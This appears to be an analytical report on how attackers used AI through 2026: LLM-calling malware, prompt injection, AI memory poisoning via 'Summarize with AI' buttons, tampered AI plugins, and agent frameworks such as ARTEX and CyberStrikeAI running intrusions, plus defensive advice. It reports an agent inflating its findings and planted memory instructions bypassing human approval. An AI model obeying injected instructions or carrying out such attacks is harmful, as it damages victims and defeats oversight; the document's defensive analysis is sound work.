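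Much of the public evidence comes from Google, which can see requests to its own Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) listed five programs and marked each as experimental or observed in operations. The table adds three that researchers described in 2026.

| Program | What the model does | Used in real attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Yes, against Ukraine |
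| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's computer for more passwords and keys | Yes |
| FRUITSHELL | Nothing, but the program contains text meant to mislead AI security tools | Yes |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the program's own code | No, still in development or testing |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | No, a proof of concept |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that downloads and starts more malware | Probably only tests |
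| PROMPTSPY | Chooses where to tap and swipe on an Android phone | Unclear |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Helps choose the program's next action | Unknown |

APT28, a Russian state group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, used the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukrainian targets in 2025. PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. While the victim used it, the malware queried Qwen, a Chinese model, in the background through the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, then ran the commands it received without checking them. Google Threat Intelligence Group had never seen malware query a language model in a live operation. But iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reported that Google had not confirmed whether this worked reliably.

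The commands were simple, and any competent programmer could have written them in advance. The model may have helped APT28 hide the program, but it gave the group no new ability. The developers later added conventional obfuscation, which suggests that they didn't think the model hid the program well enough.

QUIETVAULT depends less on an attacker's account because it uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer. It first steals access tokens for GitHub and for NPM, a similar code-sharing service, and then uses those tools to look for other secrets.

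HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025, comes closer to malware that gets its code on demand. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how the malware sends a fixed request to Gemini and receives source code in return. A legitimate Windows component turns this "second-stage" code into a working program in the computer's memory, so antivirus software has no file of the code to scan. The program then downloads and starts another piece of malware.

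Gemini was unlikely to refuse such an ordinary request. But the model didn't write the final malware, so security software could still recognise that part. Google suspected that one person or a small group was testing the idea. A single account had uploaded many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, and one of the built-in requests was only for a program that displayed a greeting.

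PROMPTFLUX was even less finished. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour, but in another the author had switched off the self-update function. Google concluded that the malware in its current state couldn't compromise a device.

Using a model makes more sense in PROMPTSPY, because phone screens differ between manufacturers and versions, and a fixed list of taps that works on one phone may fail on another. The program sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returns the next tap or swipe. ESET, the security company that discovered PROMPTSPY, reported that the malware used this method to pin itself in the list of recent apps so that it would keep running.

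Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a later edition from May, reports that PROMPTSPY's operators could also replace its Gemini keys remotely, so cancelling one key would not necessarily stop it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the malware in its official store, but didn't say whether it had infected anybody.

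### Was "experimental" still accurate in late 2026?

In March, Microsoft described malware that calls a language model as "experimental and uneven". This understated the use of PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, which Google had reported in real operations four months earlier, but it fit most of the other programs.

In September, Cisco Talos disclosed CLOSEDQUORUM, malware designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) explains that it consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before it acts, and can continue if one is unavailable. It has no built-in way for a person to give it orders once it is running. Using four models is a serious attempt to avoid depending on a single one, but it also gives four companies a chance to notice the malware. Talos couldn't determine whether anybody had used it on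 a real target.

Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Talos, had expected a boom in malware that calls a language model after LAMEHUG. About a year later he found roughly nine named families, including some that researchers had built as demonstrations. He then found about 20 more samples using a tool he developed to look for traces of AI services. That doesn't look like a boom, though the count may be low partly because these programs are hard to find.

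A larger study seems to show that AI malware hardly ever reaches victims. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, examined 405 samples and found only 12 on computers that the company's software protected. The software detected all 12 by ordinary means.

However, the records end in June 2025, so they don't cover attackers' activity in late 2026. The 405 samples also include ordinary malware with an AI company's name in the filename, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. Most were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developers probably had AI help. Unit 42 also searched for exact copies of known files, which would miss a program that rewrote itself. The study is good evidence that collections of malware samples make the threat look larger than it is, but it provides little evidence about how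 well model-calling malware works.

Public evidence suggests that most of these programs were therefore still "experimental" in late 2026. Attackers made faster progress with agent frameworks that they run themselves, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Running the framework themselves lets attackers keep the prompts and keys off the victim's computer and fix the model's mistakes.

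### Prompt injection

Attackers can also target AI systems. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. This is possible because the model receives both its instructions and the material as text, and can confuse the two. Unlike someone attempting a jailbreak, the user may not know anything is wrong.

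The damage an attacker can do by hiding instructions in an email depends heavily on what a company allows its AI assistant to do. Suppose the assistant reads incoming email, and an attacker sends a message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest invoices. An assistant that can only write summaries might produce a misleading one, but an assistant that can send email might give the invoices away.

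In March, Microsoft wrote that "observed activity" included prompt injection, but it described no incident. Google's 2025 list includes a documented attempt at something similar: FRUITSHELL, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its code contains prompts intended to stop AI security tools from detecting or analysing it. Google saw attackers use the program but didn't report whether the prompts worked.

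### Tampered AI plugins and libraries

Attackers can also carry out a supply-chain attack, in which they tamper with something an AI system's owner already trusts, such as a plugin or a software library. Microsoft wrote in March that attackers were "exploring" this, but attacks of this kind had already happened by then.

In early February 2026, VirusTotal's researchers reported that attackers had published malicious packages disguised as add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. Installing one of these add-ons, called skills, could give the attacker the same access as the agent. In response, OpenClaw's developers had VirusTotal scan every skill in the agent's public marketplace.

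A more damaging case came in late March, after Microsoft's report. A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which lets a program use models from many companies. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP inserted a program that stole cloud passwords and access keys, then made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. LiteLLM was an especially useful target because it handles keys for AI services.

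Thieves can sell those keys or use them to run models at the victim's expense. SecurityBrief reported an intrusion, investigated by Google, in which the attacker used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run them. Malware can also use stolen keys to reach a model, as PROMPTSTEAL probably did with stolen tokens.

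These attacks all exploited the software and accounts around the models. The leading models were much harder to compromise, and Google Threat Intelligence Group saw none of the state hacking groups or propaganda operations it tracked in 2025 attack them directly. It did see companies and researchers trying to copy Gemini's abilities by collecting its answers to train other models. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts.

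### AI recommendation poisoning

Ordinary companies also used a technique that Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning, which it described in a February post (Microsoft, 2026). A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants store facts and preferences between conversations, so an assistant that saves this instruction may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button.

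Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. Free software lets website owners add such a button easily, and its makers advertise it as a way to get AI assistants to cite a site more often.

Microsoft suggests the technique is "already widespread", but that is hard to judge from these figures. It found the prompts in links from email traffic, but doesn't say how much traffic it searched, how many emails contained them, how many people clicked, or how often an assistant saved the instruction. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

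Microsoft documented real attempts to influence assistants but no resulting losses, and the harms in the February post are hypothetical. In one, a finance director spends millions on a cloud supplier that a manipulated assistant recommended. In another, a small business invests its reserves in cryptocurrency and collapses.

Microsoft had also seen the practice only in marketing. Its February post states that every case involved "real companies, not hackers or scammers", and the March report repeats this. Its warning that threat actors could use the technique to manipulate decisions or spread propaganda is therefore based on precedent and on the method being available to them too. Criminals already manipulate search results to lead people to malware, using methods that resemble those of ordinary marketers.

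Criminals have also exploited people's trust in AI answers without altering an assistant's memory. In December 2025, Google saw attackers use the public sharing features of several chatbots to publish conversations that seemed to explain how to fix a common computer problem. The instructions included a command that installed malware, and the attackers bought advertisements to bring victims to these conversations.

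That method works as soon as the victim follows the instructions. Memory poisoning is slower, because the attacker has to wait until the user asks a relevant question and acts on the answer. Most criminals who can get someone to click a link would probably rather steal a password. Memory poisoning would better suit a fraudulent investment site or a propaganda outlet, since both benefit when an assistant keeps recommending them.

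## AI agents that carry out steps of an attack

In its March report, Microsoft wrote that it had "not yet observed large-scale use of agentic AI by threat actors". It gave reliability and operational problems as the main reasons, and mentioned only "early signals" of a change. By late November, the company had named six groups that were abusing a single agent program, ARTEX. The evidence suggests that this difference arose partly because attackers changed very quickly and partly because Microsoft had underestimated them in March.

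### What an agent adds to a chatbot

Suppose a woman has 20,000 family photos on her computer and wants an album with one good picture from each month. A chatbot can write a program that sorts the photos by date. When she runs it, the program can't open some of the files, so she pastes the error message into the chat and gets a new version. After an hour she may have her album, but she has to run every program and report every result herself.

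An agent takes over that part of the work. It consists of a model and a surrounding program, often called a framework, that can run commands on her computer. She types in the goal once. The model writes the sorting program, the framework runs it and sends back any error message, and the model writes a correction. This continues until the album is finished or she stops it. The framework can also run several agents at once, each working on a different year of photos. The model may be the same one behind the chatbot.

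An agent that can retry failed steps is much more likely to finish its task. Malware that needs ten good replies in a row, each with a 95% chance, finishes about 60% of the time. An agent that notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, would finish more than 97% of the time.

Real agents don't notice every failure, though. If some of the photos have no date, the model may guess one and report that the album is complete. No error message appears to prompt a second try, and the woman finds out when she sees a Christmas photo filed under July. An agent inside someone else's network can make the same kind of mistake.

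### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

On 13 November 2025, almost four months before Microsoft's report, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said the group got into a small number of them. It had noticed the activity in mid-September and banned the accounts.

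People chose the targets and built a framework around Claude. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve moving from examining a system to breaking into it, or to decide which data to take.

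A figure like 80 to 90% depends on what counts as work. If every action counts equally, a thousand routine scans far outweigh the single decision to attack a ministry. Humans did a small share of the work by volume, but that share included choosing objectives and targets, which Microsoft says people still control.

Claude's mistakes also fit Microsoft's point about reliability. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a secret discovery. These mistakes produced no error message, so somebody had to check the results, which reduces the time an agent saves. Anthropic described such mistakes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

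Several security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could get them to do. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, which other companies use to look for the same attack on their own networks. Sceptics also pointed out that the group had relied on well-known hacking tools and that few of its attacks had worked.

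The complaint about the lack of indicators is fair, because outsiders can't check the 80 to 90% estimate without them. But Anthropic ran the model, so it could see both the group's instructions and Claude's actions. An investigator examining a victim's network would see only the actions, with no record of who or what had chosen them. Anthropic's incentives don't show whether the estimate is accurate, since the company benefits if its models seem powerful but is harmed if they seem dangerous.

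Tentler's objection looked weaker a year later, when several groups were using agents in real intrusions, often with cheaper models than Claude. This makes it harder to argue that attackers could not have got this much out of a model, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's estimate for 2025 was right.

### JADEPUFFER, the agent that lost its hostage

Sysdig's analysis of an attack it named JADEPUFFER makes the strongest claim so far that an agent ran an extortion scheme by itself. Sysdig published the analysis on 1 July 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026). The attack began on an internet-facing server with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent collected passwords for cloud and AI services there, then moved to a separate system that the victim's business depended on, where it encrypted a database and destroyed data. Security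 Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* describes the attack as happening "without a human at the keyboard".

Sysdig called it "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model", but Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the administrator password for the database came from a separate, earlier break-in. The agent therefore didn't have to obtain administrator access, which may have been the hardest part. It did the later work, which included using more than 600 short programs to gather passwords and delivering the ransom demand.

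Microsoft's podcast was a little more cautious than Sysdig. The description of *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an August episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast with two Sysdig employees, calls the attack "one of the first" of its kind and mentions the "direction of a threat actor". The two accounts are compatible if a person supplied the password and the goal and then let the agent work alone. "End-to-end" would then cover everything from the break-in to the ransom demand, but not the preparation.

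Whether the case came first also depends on how ransomware is defined. In 2025, a criminal used Claude Code for much of the same work while extorting at least 17 organisations, but stole data without encrypting it, so the attacks weren't ransomware in the traditional sense.

The agent also lost the data it had encrypted, which Cawley (2026) reported as a notable feature of the attack in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*. An experienced ransomware gang would try hard to avoid this mistake. A gang that can't return the data may still collect one payment from a victim who doesn't know, but later victims have good reason to refuse.

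The agent could complete each technical step and still defeat the purpose of the attack. This kind of incompetent attacker is worse for the victim than a competent one, because even paying the ransom won't help. Unreliable agents therefore limit criminals' earnings more than they limit the damage.

JADEPUFFER showed that an AI agent could carry an attack from one machine to another and destroy something valuable, which goes well beyond helping with research. It doesn't contradict Microsoft's March statement, because that statement was about large-scale use and JADEPUFFER was a single attack.

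### ARTEX and the six groups that used it

The group that Anthropic caught had to build its own framework, but from July 2026 attackers could download one. A developer with the username Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub that month for authorised penetration tests, according to an FBI alert from 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and several specialised agents turn it into commands and run them.

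ARTEX doesn't contain a model, so the user has to connect one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The FBI reports that attackers mostly chose Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular because they were cheap, capable enough and had few visible safeguards.

That choice removes one of the attackers' operational problems. Anthropic could interrupt the espionage campaign because it controlled the accounts. It can't do this to a group that uses another company's model, and if the attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, there is no account for any company to close.

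Attackers were using ARTEX by August, within weeks of its release. The developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then other people had copied and adapted it, and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO was available. On 5 November, the security company Check Point published *Inside ARTEX* (2026), which counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the program. Of these, 1,608 were running and open to the internet at the time.

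The 1,608 copies don't each represent a separate attacker, since one group can run several and some presumably belonged to the professional testers for whom the developer had intended the program. The count also leaves out every copy behind a firewall, and the FBI thinks the real total is probably much higher. A month after the developer withdrew the program, attackers would still have had about 160 copies even if only one in ten of the visible ones belonged to them.

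On 25 November, Microsoft named six groups that it said had used ARTEX to explore networks, attack passwords and exploit flaws in web applications. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese, Storm-0940 is China-aligned, and Storm-3358 is a financially motivated criminal group.

Salt Typhoon is the most surprising name on the list because it already has skilled hackers and is known for breaking into American telephone companies. Microsoft's analysts had suggested in March that experienced groups might be slower to adopt AI. But Salt Typhoon tried this program within five months of its release, probably because it saved time on routine work.

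#### Victims and attempts

Storm-3358 began targeting financial organisations in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). The FBI describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions, also financially motivated, in which the attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people, one of the few figures for ARTEX that measures a loss.

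Other lists mix victims with targets. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI incidents, adds Indian financial institutions, the British domain registrar 123 Reg and the European Commission. It says campaigns linked to ARTEX "targeted" them, which doesn't necessarily mean the attackers broke in.

Accounts differ most on what happened to the 2,250 or more Microsoft 365 tenants in Storm-0940's ConnectWise attack. The FBI writes that the attack "enabled access" to them, while Bureau of AI gives the same number for attempted sign-ins. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access at some.

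Microsoft said most of the targeting failed, so treating the FBI's figure as a number of victims probably overstates the damage considerably.

#### What the operators did

Check Point could see inside attackers' own ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which they give orders, so it had an unusually good view of how much the attackers did themselves. It found that they could set an objective and leave the agents to find and exploit weaknesses, "often with very little human involvement". The FBI also says that ARTEX needs little human input after that first instruction.

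This is better evidence of autonomy than the speed of an attack, since a console can show what the operator asked for. But the sample may be skewed, because Check Point could most easily study operators who had left their consoles open to the internet, and people that careless may also supervise their agents less than a professional spy would.

Microsoft's claim in March that people keep control of objectives still fits these attacks, but its claim about targeting fits less well. *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (Microsoft, 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets. These are passwords that a program uses to log in to an organisation's cloud services, and developers sometimes publish them by mistake with their code. Agents then used the exposed secrets to act inside the organisations they belonged to.

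An attacker who starts such a search decides what to look for but doesn't know whose secrets will turn up. The victims are the organisations whose developers made a mistake. A person may still have picked out the interesting results, but the attack no longer requires anyone to choose a target at the start.

ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous network traffic, which may set off alarms. In some of the attacks the FBI describes, security software blocked the agents when they tried to reach the central servers that manage an organisation's accounts. But the FBI is concerned that an attack can be over before defenders respond to the alarms.

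Noise is therefore a smaller problem for a thief who leaves within hours than for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year. Groups such as Salt Typhoon may use ARTEX mainly to find a way in and then switch to quieter methods, although the public evidence doesn't show this.

### The CyberStrikeAI intrusions

The best timeline of an attack with an agent framework comes from an internet provider that Microsoft has not named. Maniath and Jasmin described the intrusion on 1 December. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, another platform for authorised security tests, against servers running Linux, an operating system common in data centres and telecommunications.

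The attackers got in through an internet-facing web application. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the operation was searching subscriber records, including names, addresses and telephone numbers, about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes it had placed web shells, small programs that let an outsider run commands through a website, on three more servers. The first server's settings had led to a way to upload files to another machine, and the same method worked on the others.

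Microsoft considered most of the techniques familiar, but how the operation handled failure is more revealing. When logins to a database failed, it tried other accounts and settings. When one of its programs misread a list of addresses, it produced a repaired version. When its servers couldn't connect directly to an outside machine, it found one server with a working route and sent the others' traffic through it within minutes.

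The operation kept collecting data while it spread to other servers and built the new route out. A skilled person could do any one of these tasks, and a well-prepared team could do them all at once, but one person working by hand could hardly keep up this pace.

Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that these times "cover observed activity only" and leave out any preparation. If the attackers studied the web application for a week beforehand, the seven minutes cover only the last part of their work. The whole observed intrusion, from the first contact with the console until the provider contained it, took a few hours.

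#### Who did what at the internet provider?

There is good evidence that CyberStrikeAI was involved. The compromised servers had communicated with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI console, so the attackers controlled a copy of the program. But Microsoft cautions that it can't tell from this how the attackers carried out each step, or which parts they left to the AI.

Microsoft's evidence doesn't support Decipher's stronger claim that the operation "autonomously" set up the new route for its traffic. CyberStrikeAI has features for human oversight, and an operator who watched the connections fail could have suggested or approved the solution. The rapid corrections make it very likely that AI did much of the work, but ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not consider full autonomy established.

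Microsoft also found seven similar intrusions, which Geller (2026) describes as likely AI-enabled in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*. The victims were a government organisation, a retailer, a telecommunications and payments company, a national rail operator, a business school, a university and a web hosting provider. The attacks shared a task-labelling method, a command style and a quick cycle of failure and correction.

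ThreatRoundup reports that Microsoft couldn't connect the seven to a single operator, campaign or console. A shared style may come from a shared model, as with the emojis in Coral Sleet's malware. The pattern is a sensible reason to suspect AI, but weaker evidence than the console in the provider's case.

#### Other investigators used stronger words

CSIRT Italia, Italy's national cyber response team, warned about campaigns using ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and similar programs. The warning, quoted in The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026), describes "autonomous agents" that combined minor weaknesses into a complete attack and wrote new malicious code during the attack to get past security software.

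The Russian security company Kaspersky studied attacks on educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. After breaking in, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI and went from exploring the network to complete control of its accounts. Kaspersky's researchers argued that the program on the victim's computer no longer just carried out the operator's commands.

Part of this disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. An agent can act on its own between two instructions, such as by fixing a failed program without asking, and still depend on a person for every change of plan. CSIRT Italia and Kaspersky have good grounds for saying that agents are autonomous between instructions. None of the investigators has shown that agents commonly choose their own objectives or run a whole campaign without human preparation. JADEPUFFER is the closest case, but it seems to have started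 with a password obtained elsewhere.

Withdrawing a free program after thousands of people have seen it evidently does little to stop its misuse. ThreatBook, the Chinese security company that had bought CyberStrikeAI in September, withdrew the free version at the end of November because of the abuse. By then users had made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub, and The Hacker News found independent copies still available. The operator behind the attack on the internet provider had already switched tools. During November, a modified version of ARTEX called Hounded replaced the CyberStrikeAI console at the same address, even though ARTEX's developer had taken down the original in early October.

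### Was Microsoft right in March?

Microsoft was probably right that attackers were not yet using AI agents at large scale. Only three cases were known, which is few for a company that tracks hacking groups around the world. By 6 March, Anthropic had reported two campaigns in which an agent did much of the work, one against at least 17 organisations and the other against about 30. Coral Sleet had also used agentic tools to prepare its attacks.

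The phrase Microsoft used near the beginning of the report, "early threat actor experimentation", was less accurate. An extortionist demanding up to $500,000 and a state group trying to spy on 30 organisations are not experimenting. Microsoft could have written that a few attackers had already used agents seriously, with mixed results, which would have prepared its readers better for the rest of the year.

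"Not yet observed" is also a weaker statement than it may seem, because Microsoft could have investigated similar intrusions before March without recognising them. In the case of the internet provider, Microsoft had the recovered commands and the console's address, and it still couldn't tell which actions came from a person. Without the console, it might have attributed the whole attack to a fast, persistent team. There probably weren't many such intrusions before March, though, since ARTEX, the framework in most of the known cases, didn't exist until July.

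The statement stopped being true between August and October 2026, after holding for five to eight months. Attackers were abusing ARTEX by August, and on 23 October the press was reporting that a state-linked group had used it against hundreds of organisations. By 5 November, when Check Point published its count, the evidence was too strong for anyone to reasonably repeat the March assessment. The trend has continued upwards since then. The Hacker News reported on 30 November that, according to Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October.

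Agents were still unreliable. JADEPUFFER lost the data it was supposed to hold for ransom, and most of Storm-0940's attempts failed. But free frameworks and cheap models had made failed attempts inexpensive enough for attackers to tolerate. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, a person who spends a day on each will need about a month to get into a single organisation, while an attacker who can try 2,250 organisations in parallel will get into more than a hundred.

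That calculation works only for attackers who don't much care whom they hit. A spy who needs one ministry's files gains nothing from a hundred other break-ins, and a failed attempt that gets noticed may warn the ministry. For that kind of attack, the reliability problems Microsoft described in March still mattered in December.

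## What the report tells defenders to do

Microsoft ends the March report with advice for companies, most of which would work as well against attackers who don't use AI. That is sensible, because the chatbots and agents in the known cases mostly sped up familiar attacks. A smaller part of the advice, mainly on spotting deepfakes, depends on flaws AI still had in early 2026 but may not have in the future.

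### Treating a fraudulent hire as an insider

Microsoft advises companies to treat fraudulent hires as an insider risk, a risk from people with legitimate access. Security software that looks for break-ins will miss a Jasper Sleet worker, because he logs in with his own password on a company laptop. How he uses his access can still expose him, so Microsoft tells defenders to watch for misuse of valid credentials, abnormal access patterns and low-level activity over a long period.

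The report refers readers to Microsoft's 2025 post on Jasper Sleet for the details. One sign in that post is a new laptop that immediately downloads remote-control software and connects through a service that hides its location. Another is "impossible travel", such as an employee who supposedly lives in Ohio signing in from China. Microsoft cautions that these signs don't prove a worker is North Korean. An honest employee on holiday could trigger the travel alert, but would be much less likely to show several of the signs at once.

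### Checks before hiring

In its October 2026 follow-up, IntelFusions reports, Microsoft advised recruiters to:

- look harder at staff who come through staffing firms
- check that a candidate's phone number and social profiles aren't shared with other accounts
- contact references by phone or video
- treat it as a warning sign if a candidate can't appear on camera across several interviews.

Microsoft had already recommended all four checks in its 2025 post, along with asking candidates to hold their identity documents up to the camera, requiring notarised proof of identity and keeping recordings of interviews.

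The check for shared details relies on the workers' habit of reusing personas. Calling references also makes the fraud harder because the workers need someone to answer the phone, whereas they could use ChatGPT to write a referee's email.

The camera checks are weaker, because a worker can hold up a doctored licence or pay an American to attend the interview. Recording the interview helps employers detect paid stand-ins, because they can compare the person they interviewed with the person who later joins meetings.

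In April, Microsoft (2026) described how employers could also look for suspicious behaviour in the logs of their recruitment software, using Workday as the example. It conceded that this activity can be hard to distinguish from ordinary job hunting.

### Judging messages by more than their language

For phishing, Microsoft recommends detection based on "behavioral signals, delivery infrastructure, and message context" rather than only on language or fixed signatures. Suppose a school's finance office gets an email in perfect English, apparently from its caterer, with a link to a new payment page. A filter can't flag the email for bad grammar, but it can detect that the sender's domain was registered yesterday, that the school has never received email from this address before, and that the link leads to a site unrelated to the caterer.

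An attacker with a language model can rewrite the email a hundred times for almost nothing, but needs new domains and accounts to change the rest. Attackers can also evade fixed signatures by revising their code. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an attacker who used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine it until it avoided detection.

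These methods work less well if the fraudster has broken into the caterer's real email account, as customers of EvilTokens could. The address and message history are then genuine, and only the new bank details are out of place. The best check is for the school to phone the caterer on a number it already has.

### Multi-factor authentication that phishing can't defeat

Microsoft tells companies to require multi-factor authentication for every account, on all devices and in all locations. The firewall attacks of early 2026 worked only where this protection was missing.

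However, the March report doesn't recommend a particular kind of multi-factor authentication, and services such as Tycoon2FA can defeat the kind that relies on codes by relaying them from a fake login page. A passkey prevents this because it is a secret key, stored on the user's device, that the browser will use only at the web address the user created it for. In the main findings of its 2026 annual report, Microsoft (2026) counts passkeys and other phishing-resistant methods among the best safeguards against attacks, so their absence from the March list is a significant gap.

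Even passkeys don't stop every trick. Many services let people sign in on a television or printer by entering a short code on another device, a method called device code flow. A criminal can start such a login and persuade the victim to enter the code on the real website. The victim then signs in with their passkey as usual, which approves the criminal's login. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft advised companies in October to block device code flow wherever possible.

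### Protecting the company's own AI

For companies that run AI systems, Microsoft recommends Prompt Shields, a service that checks the text going into a model for jailbreaks and hidden instructions. It also recommends "groundedness detection", which compares a model's answer with the documents it is supposed to use. This can catch an invented answer, but not one that repeats a false statement an attacker has planted in those documents.

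In a summary published in November, Microsoft (2026) reported that malicious links made up 52% of the attack activity it observed on its Azure AI services, jailbreaks 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. These are shares of attempts that Microsoft noticed, so they don't show which kind did the most damage.

Filters work poorly against the last two kinds, which depend on what an assistant is allowed to do. Asking a person to approve risky actions helps, but Microsoft's testers found that people ignored the requests and that an instruction planted in an assistant's memory could bypass them. Microsoft therefore wants each agent to have its own identity and a named person responsible for it. A company can then shut off a misbehaving agent without locking out an employee.

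### How well people and tools spot deepfakes

Microsoft lists several signs of a deepfake video. The software has to track a face and redraw it in every frame, so fast movement, a change in lighting, or an object passing in front of the face can cause visible errors. The lips may be slightly out of sync with the voice. Microsoft also mentions exaggerated expressions, duplicated or misplaced limbs, and torn or pixelated edges around the face, ears and glasses.

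An interviewer could test for some of these by asking a candidate to turn their head or cover their nose. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in 108 live video sessions. Six volunteers appeared either as themselves or behind a real-time face swap, and followed random instructions while a program looked for signs of a fake. The researchers measured how often the program rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real session; guessing would score 50%. The program scored 88% while the volunteers sat still and 99% when its results for all the actions were averaged.

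The individual signs were less reliable. Head movements seemed to help, but with six volunteers the improvement could be chance. Changes of expression made no clear difference. When people covered part of their face, the program's score against FaceFusion, one of the two face-swap tools, fell from 91% to 84%. FaceFusion has a feature that leaves a hand in front of the face untouched, which probably explains the drop, although the researchers didn't test the tool without it. If it does, FaceFusion's developers had already largely fixed one of the flaws on Microsoft's list.

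The complete system that Firc and colleagues built missed 2 of 72 fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of 36 genuine sessions. At those rates, an employer that interviewed 990 honest applicants and ten fakes would flag nearly all the fakes, along with about 110 of the honest applicants. Since most of the people flagged would be honest, it would be reasonable to check them again but a serious mistake to reject them because of the flag.

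People do worse without such help. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants caught 72% of deepfake videos and recognised 79% of real ones. They were just as confident about the fakes, so an interviewer's confidence is a poor guide. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used newer videos that seven recent models had generated from scratch. Participants caught only 52.6% of these and recognised 76% of the real videos. They caught 25% of one model's videos and wrongly called 24% of the real ones fake, which suggests that they couldn't tell that model's videos from real ones.

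Those clips were silent and lasted five seconds, whereas an interviewer can listen for half an hour and ask the candidate to move. A fake applicant would also probably use something closer to a face swap than to a video generated from scratch. The same participants caught 69% of the FaceFusion videos, though results for other face-swap methods ranged from 42% to 80%. Still photos, such as the portraits on CVs, may be harder to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies of fake face photos, and in many of them untrained people did little better than chance on high-quality fakes.

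For photos, Microsoft suggests "open-source tools such as FaceForensics++". FaceForensics++ is best known as a 2019 collection of manipulated face videos that researchers use to train detectors. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on it, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on an established collection of face swaps and animated faces, but between 44% and 70% on the new videos. The test didn't cover still photos, but it gives good reason not to trust a detector trained only on old fakes. Newer training data doesn't always help. Retraining the best detector on videos from a single newer model raised its average score from 76% to 82% in one case and lowered it to 72% in another.

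Other tools do better, but they have limits. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) compares 19 detectors on 1,000 videos from ten collections, and the best scored 84.5% on the same measure. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a prototype that tracks where a caller looks. The prototype was right 82.5% of the time but might wrongly flag people with a squint.

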